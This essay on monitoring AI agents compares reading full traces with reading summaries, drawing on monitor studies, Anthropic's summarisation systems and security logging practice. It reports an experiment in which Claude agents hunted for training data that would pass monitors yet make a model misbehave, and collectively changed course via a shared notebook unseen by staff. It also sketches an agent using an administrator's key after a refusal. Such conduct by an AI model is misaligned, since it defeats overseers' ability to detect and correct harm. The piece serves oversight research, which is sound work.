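Cao and colleagues tested this with programs that AI agents had written to play games and run services. The agents had also written checks meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong. In Seaquest, an arcade game about a submarine, one program checked that the number of divers aboard rose whenever the submarine reached a diver. The researchers then ran the program in an altered game where divers swam away. The submarine never reached one, so the check was never triggered, and no alarm sounded even though rescues fell to zero.

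Across 20 Seaquest programs, such checks missed 52% of failures. The researchers first tried a better alarm rule, which learned how often each check normally failed and raised an alarm outside that range. It missed 61% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 3%. They then gave the checks more statistics from the execution record, without changing the programs. Adding statistics known to respond to the change cut misses to 4%. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics left misses at 50%, but adding 32 chosen at random also cut them to 4%. The full record already contained the evidence, and most of the improvement came from adding it to the checks' input.

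Xu's experiments show that language models can also fail to use information they have. In the tests, an assistant serving several customers states a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and a monitor has to decide whether it belongs to a different customer. Xu controlled the total variation distance by changing how the leaked values were drawn. When the leaked values were as plausible as the correct ones, the distance was 0, and nine language models did no better than chance, which is the best any monitor could do. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, the distance was 1. A 20-line program scored 100% in that case, but the models averaged 60.9%.

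Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same advice did not help when the leaked values were plausible (50.3% before and 49.2% after). Better instructions helped only when the transcript already contained the evidence.

Real monitors fail to use much of what they read, so a shorter record can sometimes help them, and some experiments have found monitors that perform better with less. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information is available to a monitor but doesn't predict how much of it the monitor will use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls the inequality "a foundational starting point, not a method-selection theorem". Summarising lowers the best performance a monitor could achieve, but a good summary can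 bring the monitor closer to that limit. If the limit is still well above what the monitor achieved with the full trace, the summary may be worth the lost detail.

### A different question or another source

These results all depend on the choice of H. In the supplier example, a summary that consisted only of "bank account changed" or "bank account unchanged" would preserve the full gap of 0.89. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, because the rest of the trace adds no information about that question. The same summary would not show whether the agent had used an administrator's key after the software refused its first request. The writer of a summary has to decide which questions matter, and an investigator may ask a different one months later.

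The results also assume that the monitor has only the summary. They may not apply to a work report if the agent draws on information that isn't in the trace, such as reasoning that the provider withholds. If the monitor also consults a source outside the trace, such as the accounting software's change history, the limit depends on everything it reads.

Xu measured how much a second source can help when the leaked value is plausible. Models that had to imagine how the assistant would have answered with different data for the other customers stayed at chance (50.4%). Their imagined answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90.0% when the monitor reran the request with different data and compared the answers. Six models scored 100% when they had the customer's true stored value and a rule for comparing it, but averaged only 68.2% without the rule.

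## The case for summarising before review

A summary lowers the limit on what a monitor can detect, but a trace helps only if someone reads it. In the example of a million supplier runs, a monitor with the traces caught 90 of the 100 bad runs, and a monitor with the summaries caught 27. If staff had time to read only 1% of the traces, chosen at random, they would catch about one bad run.

Organisations are usually this short of readers. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) describes the first week in which its staff used Claude Opus 4 for coding, when the agents produced about 15,000 runs. A model reviewed more than 95% of them, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious, about one in 300. Model review can also be incomplete. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's later monitors covered some kinds of internal traffic completely, but only 25% of impactful tool calls from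 common coding agents.

A monitor that read every run in full, but one at a time, would still miss some harms. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, and the difference becomes obvious only when someone sees hundreds of clicks on unrelated advertisements together.

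Most monitoring systems rely on classifiers, models that score each interaction for particular kinds of harm. A tester and a click farm might each produce 500 scores of 0.02, and no total or average of those scores would distinguish them. Classifiers also tend to miss harms that nobody thought of when training them. Reading the full interactions side by side isn't practical, because 300 interactions of 200,000 tokens each come to 60 million tokens. Summaries of 300 tokens each come to 90,000 tokens, which fits in a single request to a model.

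### From interactions to a usage report

Sumers and colleagues developed their method, hierarchical summarization, to monitor computer use, which Anthropic launched in October 2024. In the first stage, a model reads one interaction (a prompt and Claude's response) and reduces it to a few hundred tokens of text under set headings, including what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes and the languages used. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens because the prompt can contain a long history with many screenshots. The researchers keep the summariser's exact prompt secret to make the summariser harder for attackers to manipulate.

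In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The report breaks the user's activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

The model's instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns a tier as it summarises. Staff use the tiers to decide which reports a person should read. The model also has instructions to flag anything overtly harmful that the definitions don't cover, and it did so when users tried to buy explosive precursors and components.

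A reviewer then reads the usage report. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a possible violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of prompts. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

The summariser is told which kinds of harm matter, so it is more likely to keep the relevant details than a model told only to describe what happened. But its instructions focus on misuse by users. In the supplier case, the user was a clerk with an innocent request, so a summary organised around the user's intent would probably begin with the postal address.

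Apart from activity by known red-teamers (people who test a system by attacking it), the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They conclude that existing protections were largely effective. That conclusion depends partly on the summaries, so it is weaker evidence about harms the summaries might have missed.

### Clio and later systems

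Anthropic had already built a broader system, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. A model summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and a model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Hierarchical summarisation usually looks at one user in depth, whereas Clio looks for patterns across many users. The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would cost only $48.81, though agent runs are often much longer.

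Clio found a network of accounts all asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found many accounts using the same complex prompt to generate sexually explicit role-play. Some of the abuse Clio found was in formats that a search for matching text would have missed. However, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a harm is absent.

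Anthropic has continued to use summaries in live monitoring. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists hierarchical summarization as a way to monitor computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity. It gives automated influence operations as an example of misuse that may be visible only in aggregate.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a related use of summaries. ChatGPT can use short notes about earlier conversations when there is a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, because a request that looks ordinary may be alarming in light of something the user wrote the week before. In tests of risks that emerged across conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others, although these gains also reflect changes in training. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the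 notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factuality, which suggests that the model was better at selecting relevant information than at reporting it accurately.

### What the validation measured

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of single computer-use interactions with the originals, which came from both internal red-teaming and real use. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (whether it was free of invented content) and completeness (whether it captured everything important). Counting "Mostly" as sufficient, they judged 96% of summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm.

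These are good results for such heavy compression, but the remaining 2% would be 20,000 incomplete summaries in a million interactions. Some of the other summaries also had minor gaps, which "Mostly" allowed.

More seriously, the 98% is an average over what Sumers and colleagues call a "diversified sample", which did not consist only of harmful cases. If 100 interactions in a million were harmful, the summaries of all 100 could be incomplete and the overall figure could still be 98%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of harmful interactions had incomplete summaries, a team would need to check about 150 harmful interactions and find no incomplete summaries. The post doesn't give the sample size or separate results for harmful interactions.

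In the Clio study, raters judged the summaries accurate for 93 of 100 random conversations and 98 of 100 that Anthropic's automated tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The most common error was leaving out some of the user's requests in a long conversation on several topics, but the model typically kept the more harmful ones. Encouragingly, this suggests that summarisers don't drop details at random. Still, the harm in the flagged conversations was plain enough for an automated tool to notice, and a changed account number might not be. With a sample of only 100, the true error rate for flagged conversations could also be as high as about 7%.

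There is no comparable published figure for the usage reports. Sumers and colleagues call them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" and say that they measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgments, but they don't give the numbers. Even those numbers might not reveal missed harms, because reviewers read the report first and opened the originals only if it suggested a violation. They would probably have recorded a harm missing from the report as harmless use.

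Reports built from many summaries can also seem more useful than they are. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) used a similar method to study AI agents learning to play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal. One model summarised each run and then each batch of runs, and another used the batch summaries to propose 14 hypotheses about how the agents' behaviour changed during training. Three experts rated these hypotheses highly, but only three of the 14 significantly helped model judges tell early-training passages from later ones. When a different method looked for recurring features in the full text of the runs, 26 of 29 hypotheses passed the test. The comparison may be unfair to the summaries, because the judges saw passages of only 250 tokens, too short to show a long-term strategy.

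### Monitors that read summaries

Two groups outside Anthropic have tested whether summaries help a monitor. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden user with full privileges. Monitors that judged the agents' actions step by step typically detected 65–85% of the malicious tasks. Hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the stronger of two monitor models. But the researchers measured detection only on malicious tasks and did not report a false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so part of the improvement could come from monitors flagging more tasks whether or not they were harmful.

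Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, took false alarms into account. They had a model write a factual account of each run, called a ledger, without knowing which rules anyone would later check. A second copy of the model then read only the ledger and scored how likely the run was to have broken a given rule. The researchers compared these scores with those the same model gave after reading the whole run. They used AUC, the probability that a run that broke the rule scores higher than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance.

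Ledgers gave significantly better results than full runs on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. The advantage was especially large for a rule against emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, where the model's AUC was 0.840 with the ledger and 0.591 with the full run. A model more than twice the size reached only 0.630 with the full run. In one set of runs, the median length was about 27,800 tokens, and the target length for a ledger was about 1,100. Checking eight rules separately took about 240,000 tokens per run with the originals and 45,000–50,000 with ledgers, including the tokens used to write them. For a single rule, however, reading the original used slightly fewer tokens.

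This is the best evidence that a summary can bring a monitor closer to the limit set by the data processing inequality. But much of the benefit may come from organising the evidence rather than discarding the rest. When Nagarajan and colleagues told the model given the full run to list the relevant actions first, its AUC on rules that combined several facts was 0.772, compared with 0.780 for ledgers scored the same way.

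Ledgers also did worse than the larger model with full runs on rules that involved counting orders or adding up payments. They left out evidence from long computer-use outputs and from the contents of messages, and sometimes did not show who had taken an action. These weaknesses matter for the supplier case, where the evidence is a few digits inside a request that the agent sent during a computer-use run.

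### Repeated harms and single events

If the first summary omits a detail, the usage report can't recover it. The second stage can also drop details that survived the first. For example, a 1,000-token report covering 300 interactions has room for about three tokens per interaction, so it can't mention most of them individually. A harmful event that occurs once will reach the report only if the model prioritises it at both stages.

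A harm that happens repeatedly is much more likely to appear in at least one summary. The table is based on the assumptions that each summary of a harmful interaction has a 30% chance of mentioning the detail that reveals the harm, as in the supplier example, and that these chances are independent.

| Harmful interactions by one user | Chance that at least one summary mentions the detail |
|---|---|
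| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

A click farm would therefore be hard to miss even with mediocre summaries, but a single changed bank account could easily go unnoticed. This assumes that errors in the summaries are independent, which is optimistic. If the summariser describes every click on an advertisement as "tested a button on a web page", all 500 summaries will contain the same error and the usage report will describe the clicks as testing.

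A reassuring summary also affects what people choose to read. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August 2026 report, recounts an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while trying to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave. One agent wrote in the notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones, and other agents read the note and did the same. Staff were following the experiment through automated scores, the datasets and summaries, and the scores looked normal. Three days passed before someone noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook. These reviewers needed a reason to look at the originals, as reviewers do with hierarchical summarization, although the experiment used a different system.

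### Citations, random samples and classifiers

A reviewer can use the citations in a usage report to check its claims against the original interactions, but there are no citations for what the report leaves out, and extracts can leave things out too.

Random samples can reveal what the summaries left out, but they work best for frequent behaviour. If 80% of a user's 300 interactions were fraudulent clicks, a reviewer who opened five at random would almost certainly see one. If only one of the 300 was harmful, opening 20 would give the reviewer about a 7% chance of finding it. In the procedure Sumers and colleagues describe, reviewers drew the random sample only after agreeing that a report looked suspicious. This helps them avoid punishing innocent users, but it doesn't reveal how many harmful users had reports that looked innocent. To estimate that number, Anthropic would need to open a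 random sample of interactions from users whose reports raised no concern.

Classifiers provide a more independent check because they run on the original interactions. Anthropic uses several at once, each trained to detect a specific kind of violation, and can steer or stop Claude's response during the conversation. Classifiers can catch a single prohibited request even if a summary would have left it out. Summaries can also reveal what classifiers miss. By comparing the two, Tamkin and colleagues found that classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Both methods could still miss a harm like the one in the supplier run, which happened once, looked like routine work and was not something any classifier had been trained to find.

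Classifiers can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a classifier for biological risks failed to run on a system for collecting contractors' feedback from May 2025 to April 2026, a period covering about 133 million conversations. A setting meant for internal tests had switched off both the blocking of dangerous content and the logging of the classifier's findings. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and staff read 62 that it marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help, and they could check only because Anthropic had kept the conversations themselves.

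## The case for keeping the full record: evidence from security investigations

If Anthropic had not stored the original conversations, it could not have checked what its inactive classifier had missed. Many investigators of computer intrusions likewise want organisations to store everything first and make filtered or shortened copies afterwards.

Advocates of keeping the full record argue that nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. In *Anomaly Sampling*, a talk on network security, Moore (2006) says that after a break-in, an investigator asks when the intruder acted, how they did it and which other machines they reached. The answers may lie in a login or a connection that looked ordinary for months. The American Hospital Association, in *CISA releases guidance on best practices for event logging and cyberthreat detection*, warns against finding out during an incident that nobody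 logged the useful data.

### Packets and flows

Computers exchange data over a network in packets, each with a header, which includes the sender's and recipient's addresses, and a payload, which is the content. Full packet capture copies every packet whole. A flow record summarizes all the packets of one connection in a single entry. *Characteristics of Network Flow Anomalies* (Barford and Plonka, 2001) lists the fields in a Cisco router's flow record as the addresses and ports (numbered channels on a computer) at both ends, the protocol, the number of packets and bytes, and the start and end times. These fields show an investigator who contacted whom, when and how much they sent, but not what they sent.

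In the supplier case, a flow record might show that the agent's computer sent six kilobytes to the accounting server at 14:32. The record would look much the same whether the request changed a postcode or a bank account. A packet capture would include the new account number, but only if the organisation captured the traffic where it was unencrypted.

### What sampling hides

Routers on busy links often examine only a random sample of packets, because examining all of them takes too much memory and processing power. *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) measured how this affects attack detection. The researchers used 17 hours of packet headers from a major internet provider's link, which included known denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target). A program that looks for sudden jumps in the number of new flows found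 21 of them in the full data. The researchers then sampled the data in four ways and ran the program again.

| Sampling method | Jumps found at 1 in 10 | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random packets | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Random flows | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Smart sampling (favours large flows) | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Sample-and-hold (favours large flows) | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The rates in the table are for packet sampling. For the other three methods, the researchers chose settings that kept about the same number of flows: 36.7%, 8.0% and 1.5% of the total.

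Smart sampling and sample-and-hold tend to drop small flows because engineers designed them to measure total traffic, most of which comes from a few large flows. Most of the jumps in traffic, however, consisted of many small flows. Keeping more data did not help. On another link, smart sampling at the middle setting kept 63% of all packets, while packet sampling kept 1%.

Even an unbiased sample can hide a jump, because chance adds noise. The program compares the variance of the flow count in a short window with the variance over the whole period. Suppose the number of new flows per second has mean λ and variance σ², and the sample keeps each flow with probability p. The variance of the sampled count is then approximately

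p²σ² + λp(1 − p)

The first term comes from real changes in traffic, and the second comes from the sampling. When p is small, making it ten times smaller cuts the first term by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only about ten. At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, sampling noise made up almost 80% of the total variance.

Sampling also caused false alarms. In a port scan, an intruder tries many addresses or ports in search of a weak one. One detector counts any connection with only an opening packet as a failed attempt, and flags computers with many failures. It found 79.6% of known scanners in the full traffic and 45.6% in a sample of one packet in 500. In a sample of one in ten, it found slightly more scanners than in the full traffic, but false alarms tripled because sampling reduced many normal connections to a single packet. This is a form of wrong translation, since the record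 shows a real exchange as a failed attempt.

Some signs of an attack survive sampling better. In *Impact of packet sampling on anomaly detection metrics* (2006), Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues sampled traffic from an outbreak of the Blaster worm and found that detection based on entropy still worked, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Traffic Sampling on AATAC's DDoS Detection*. Entropy measures how evenly traffic is spread over addresses or ports, and a worm that contacts thousands of new addresses changes it even in a small sample. In *Packet Sampling for Worm and Botnet Detection in TCP Connections*, Braun, Münz and Carle propose keeping only the first packets of each connection, which can be enough to detect worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They assume, without evidence, that those packets would also be enough for an investigator. Both results concern attacks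 that repeat similar actions many times, unlike the single API call in the supplier run.

### Shrinking an audit log

An operating system can keep an audit log of every time a program opens a file, starts another program or contacts a network address. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) cites volumes of about 1 GB a day for a workstation and 3–33 GB for a web server. Organisations often delete these logs after a few days.

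Investigators turn the log into a graph in which programs, files and network connections are the points and events are the lines between them. They can trace backwards from a suspicious event to find its cause or forwards to find its effects. To save space, researchers have developed programs that merge events or drop those that seem unnecessary for tracing. *When is logging sufficient* (2025) notes that most research has been about filtering existing logs, and that there is little specific guidance on what a system must log.

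Before Michael and colleagues, researchers had tested these programs on a few example attacks and asked whether an analyst could still answer a chosen question. Michael and colleagues instead measured how much evidence remained:

share kept = |E ∩ E′| / |E|

E is the set of events that matter in the original log, and E′ is the set of events in the reduced log. They defined three versions of E, each for a different kind of attacker:

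- **Lossless:** every event matters, because an attacker might send signals through something as subtle as the timing of events.
- **Causality-preserving:** an event matters if it could have carried new information between programs, files and connections. A second read of an unchanged file doesn't count.
- **Attack-preserving:** an event matters if it meets the causality test and belongs only to the attack. Events that normal activity also produces don't count.

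The researchers broke into test machines using six known exploits, and two of the researchers marked every event that followed from each break-in. The team then applied its own versions of four existing reduction methods, along with a new method, LogApprox. The table shows how much each method shrank a separate, larger log and how much attack-preserving evidence it kept across the six break-ins.

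| Method | What it drops | Log removed | Attack evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction | Repeated reads and writes that carry no new information | 23% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Events about files and connections that no longer exist and affected nothing else | 38% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | Repeated access to files with similar names | 65% | 100% |
| Full dependence-preserving reduction | Events not needed to trace causes or effects | 85% | 7–94% |
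| Source dependence-preserving reduction | Events not needed to trace causes | 91% | 7–94% |

The two methods that removed the most data also lost the most evidence, keeping as little as 6% of it under the causality-preserving measure. This loss doesn't always prevent an investigation. Michael and colleagues point out that an earlier team used one of these methods and could still identify the attack. They also suggest that an organisation with little storage may prefer a sparse log covering a long period to a detailed log covering a short one, since investigators could at least find out how an old attack began.

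LogApprox learns patterns in the names of files that a program uses, such as Firefox's temporary files, and merges events that match. It leaves events about programs and network connections alone. It scored perfectly on the attack-preserving measure, but that score is too generous if the measure is too narrow. Under the causality-preserving measure, LogApprox kept only 36% of the evidence in its worst case. In a follow-up, *FAuST*, Inam, Goyal and colleagues (2022) studied which reduction methods work well together.

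A perfect score also doesn't show that content was preserved. If a program writes to a file twice without reading anything in between, causality-preserving reduction drops the second write, even though the two writes may have contained different data. An ordinary audit log loses little from this because it doesn't record the data, but an agent's trace can include it. The same rule could merge an API request that corrected an address with a second that replaced a bank account number.

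### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, reported in 2024 that the group had accessed email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 using a rule its staff had written to detect unusual access to email. The rule searched a log of each time a mail item was accessed, which Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium tier. Microsoft later extended the log to more customers and increased the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

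The case supports keeping more detail, although the log that revealed the intrusion covered only one well-chosen type of event and helped only because somebody had written a rule for it. The stolen key is a stronger argument for long retention. Microsoft said that because of its retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft, and the board found that the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

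In September 2024, Microsoft accidentally lost some of its customers' security logs. According to the company, an attempt to fix one fault in its log collection introduced another, which stopped some of the collecting programs from uploading data. The programs kept saving events locally, but once that storage was full, they overwrote the oldest ones. From 2 September, logs from several services, including records of logins and security alerts, were incomplete for more than two weeks.

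An organisation can therefore have gaps in its records even if its policy is to keep everything. A customer who later searched those weeks and found no suspicious login could not conclude that there had been none.

### The US federal logging rule

The most ambitious attempt to require full records was M-21-31, a memo to US government agencies titled *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). It followed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached many organisations through a software update. The memo required agencies to keep most types of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff could easily search them, and another 18 months in cheaper cold storage, but it required them to keep full packet captures for only 72 hours. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explained this limit as a compromise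 between investigative value and the cost of storage, according to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023).

Several requirements in the memo would apply well to agents. Agencies had to be able to replay the original log and, where appropriate, record the command that someone ran. In some cases they also had to log database queries, so that investigators could work out what data an intruder had taken or inserted. If logging stopped unexpectedly, the responsible staff had to receive an alert in near real time.

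Agencies had two years to comply fully with the logging rule. Government auditors found that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The White House budget office cancelled the rule on 22 May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) credits the rule with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but says that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither workable nor cost-effective for most of them.

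The replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. This cuts total retention from 30 months to 12, and the new memo does not mention packet capture. The six-month requirement is also inconsistent with the level that agencies must reach by July 2027, which requires only three months of searchable logs.

CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) quotes an executive at Elastic, which sells log-search software, who welcomed the flexibility of the change. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that agencies would have no new guidance for at least 90 days. CISA published the guidance on 20 August, exactly 90 days after the memo, as Barmettler (2026) notes in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*.

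Even this shorter rule supports part of the investigators' case. CISA warns agencies not to let a processed copy become the only lasting record of an event, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

### What full records cost

The most obvious drawback of keeping the full record is the storage it needs. The link on which Mai and colleagues counted 21 jumps carried an average of 207 megabits a second, which is modest by current standards. Capturing every packet on that one link would produce about 2.2 terabytes a day, 6.7 terabytes in 72 hours, and two petabytes in thirty months. Large logs are also slow to search. Michael and colleagues cite a finding that even a simple backward trace can take days, which is too long when the intruder is still active.

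More detail can also mean more alarms. In the example of a million supplier runs, a monitor with the full traces raised 9,999 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to dismiss, one person would need about 42 working weeks. But that work comes from acting on the records, and an organisation can store them without running every possible alarm on them. Vought distinguishes logs for continuous monitoring from logs for investigations after a suspected break-in, and allows slower retrieval for the second kind.

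A complete record also attracts attackers. The full trace of the supplier run would contain bank details, and might also contain an administrator's key if the agent had found one. Anyone who broke into the log store could take every supplier's details at once. Young's memo therefore restricted access to people who needed the logs for their work and required agencies to record who viewed them. These controls reduce the risk but don't remove it, and privacy rules may forbid keeping some of the data.

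Nobody will read most of the records. Investigators accept this because they don't know in advance which ones they will need. But unread records can't help anyone stop an attack in progress, and staff who never open them may not notice that some are missing.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

Storage cost is a weaker objection for agents. A run of 100,000 tokens contains roughly 400 kilobytes of text, so a million runs would take about 400 gigabytes. A web server's audit log reaches that size in 12 days at the upper end of the range that Michael and colleagues cite. Forty half-megabyte screenshots per run would add 20 terabytes, but that is still only about nine days of full capture on Mai's link.

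Investigators also have a stronger reason to keep content when they examine agents. An intruder often stands out by using an unfamiliar address or program, but an agent usually works from its normal computer with a valid login. In the supplier run, the flow and login records would look normal. An audit log of programs and files probably would too, because the call went to software the agent was supposed to use. Only a value inside the request was unusual. A reduction method that treated calls to the accounting software as routine could drop that value while keeping every sign that network investigators usually look for.

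An intruder also tends to leave a trail by logging in, downloading tools and moving to other machines, so investigators may be able to reconstruct one missing event from the rest. But the supplier's account number might appear in only one API call, so losing that call's contents could end the investigation.

The comparison is weaker on whether the record can be trusted, because network equipment can record traffic without relying on the computer under investigation, while the program that runs an agent often also writes the agent's log. Keeping the full log doesn't help if the program never recorded a call or the agent could alter the file.

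None of this evidence shows that a monitor should read the full record. A company could keep the contents of each API call for investigators and still give its monitor only a summary.

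## The case for keeping selected runs whole: sampling in software operations

Companies that run large online services produce more records than they can afford to keep. Huang, Chen and colleagues report in *Mint* (2024) that one e-commerce system at Alibaba generated about 20 petabytes of records a day in early 2024. Engineers usually keep a small sample of the records whole and discard the rest. They argue that a few complete records explain more about a fault than averages over every request.

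### Following one request through many machines

A single web search can involve thousands of machines running programs that different teams maintain. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues point out in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2010) that an engineer who sees only the overall response time may know that searches are slow but be unable to guess which service is at fault.

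Google built Dapper to solve this problem. It gives each incoming request an identification number, which every program that works on the request passes along. Each program writes records, called spans, of its own part of the work, and software assembles them into a tree that shows which program called which and how long each step took. Engineers call the tree a trace and the method distributed tracing. An agent's trace is similar, but its steps are model responses and tool calls.

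Engineers used Dapper's traces to find problems that averages had hidden. Brief network trouble did not affect how many searches Google could handle, but most of the unusually slow searches had run into it. A team that reviewed advertisements found that its software was querying a master database when a read-only copy would have worked and used fewer resources. The team estimated that Dapper's data had helped it cut response times about a hundredfold.

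Even a complete Dapper trace leaves out the content of each call, for privacy reasons, unless a developer chooses to add it. By default, the trace would therefore not include the supplier's new account number.

### Why averages can't answer later questions

The cheaper alternative is pre-aggregation, in which software adds each request to running counts and averages and then discards it. These totals cover every request and take up almost no space, but they can be used to answer only questions someone chose beforehand.

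Suppose a company's agents complete 2,000 runs on supplier records, and the company keeps two counts. The instruction mentioned only an address in 1,000 runs, and the agent changed a bank account in 50. After a fraud, an auditor asks how many runs fell into both groups. If A and B are the two counts and N is the total number of runs, the overlap can be anything from

max(0, A + B − N) to min(A, B)

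Here that means anything from 0 to 50, so the counts don't help. A third count would have settled the question, but only if someone had thought of it in time. Counting every combination in advance isn't practical, because 30 yes-or-no properties have more than a billion combinations.

Sampling avoids this problem only for the records it keeps. On 25 March 2024, analysts at Alibaba needed records of particular requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have known when those requests were made which ones the analysts would need. Huang and colleagues found that over 30 days, 27% of engineers' searches for traces were for ones the company had discarded, even though it combined two sampling methods.

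### Deciding at the start

A system that uses head sampling decides whether to record a request as soon as it arrives, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Dapper's first production version recorded one request in 1,024 on average. Every program that handles a request follows the same decision, so the recorded traces are complete.

The main benefit of sampling is speed. When Dapper traced every request in a web search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3%. The researchers could not measure any slowdown when it traced one request in 1,024.

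The weakness of head sampling is rare events. If it keeps a share p of runs at random and k runs misbehave, the chance of keeping at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a team keeps one run in 1,000 at random and five runs are bad, the chance of keeping at least one bad run is about 0.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would require keeping 45% of all runs.

Sigelman and colleagues accept this because, in a busy service, a notable pattern that occurs once "will surface thousands of times". At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, a fault has to occur about 3,000 times before there is a 95% chance of keeping an example. A click farm might produce that many bad runs, but a company would want to know about a changed bank account much sooner.

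The researchers also warn that sampling may miss important events in services with less traffic, and say that a service with only dozens of requests a second can trace them all without too much slowdown. Most companies' agents probably handle closer to that number of requests. The slowdown from tracing also matters less for agents, because creating a span in Dapper took about 200 nanoseconds and a model often takes seconds to respond. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* accordingly advises developers to skip sampling when they trace calls to language models and agents.

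### Deciding at the end

Tail sampling collects every span, waits for the request to finish, and then applies rules to decide whether to keep the trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops tracing standards and tools, lists errors and long delays as typical reasons to keep a trace. If five runs out of a million end in an error, a rule that keeps traces with errors will keep all five.

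However, the company must pay to collect and move every trace, including those it later discards. All the spans from one request also have to reach the same collecting program, according to OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026). The collector holds them in memory until it keeps or discards the trace. SigNoz, a monitoring company, warns that when the collector has too many traces to hold, it drops the oldest before checking them against any rule.

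### Recording everything briefly

Retroactive sampling keeps the flexible rules of tail sampling without moving all the data. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, compare their system, Hindsight, to a car's dash cam, which saves recent footage after a sudden jolt. Each machine writes full trace data to its own memory and overwrites the oldest data when space runs out. When a program detects a symptom such as an error or an unusually long delay, it triggers Hindsight to collect the trace. Each request leaves "breadcrumbs" on every machine it visits, recording where else it went, and Hindsight follows them to collect the rest of the trace.

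A trigger can also save related requests. In one test, the researchers put ten resource-intensive requests into a file system's queue, and an ordinary request behind them waited long enough to fire the trigger. Hindsight saved that request and the ten before it, including one that had caused the delay. An overseer of agents could use one suspicious run to save recent runs involving the same supplier.

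The researchers compared the methods on a test system with 93 services, modelled on Alibaba's. They marked 1% of requests at random to represent the ones an engineer would want, then measured how many of these each method captured in full.

| Method | Marked requests captured | Highest network use | Loss of peak capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | 1.4 MB/s | Almost none |
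| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s | 14% |
| Hindsight | 99–100% | 2.6 MB/s | Less than 3.5% |

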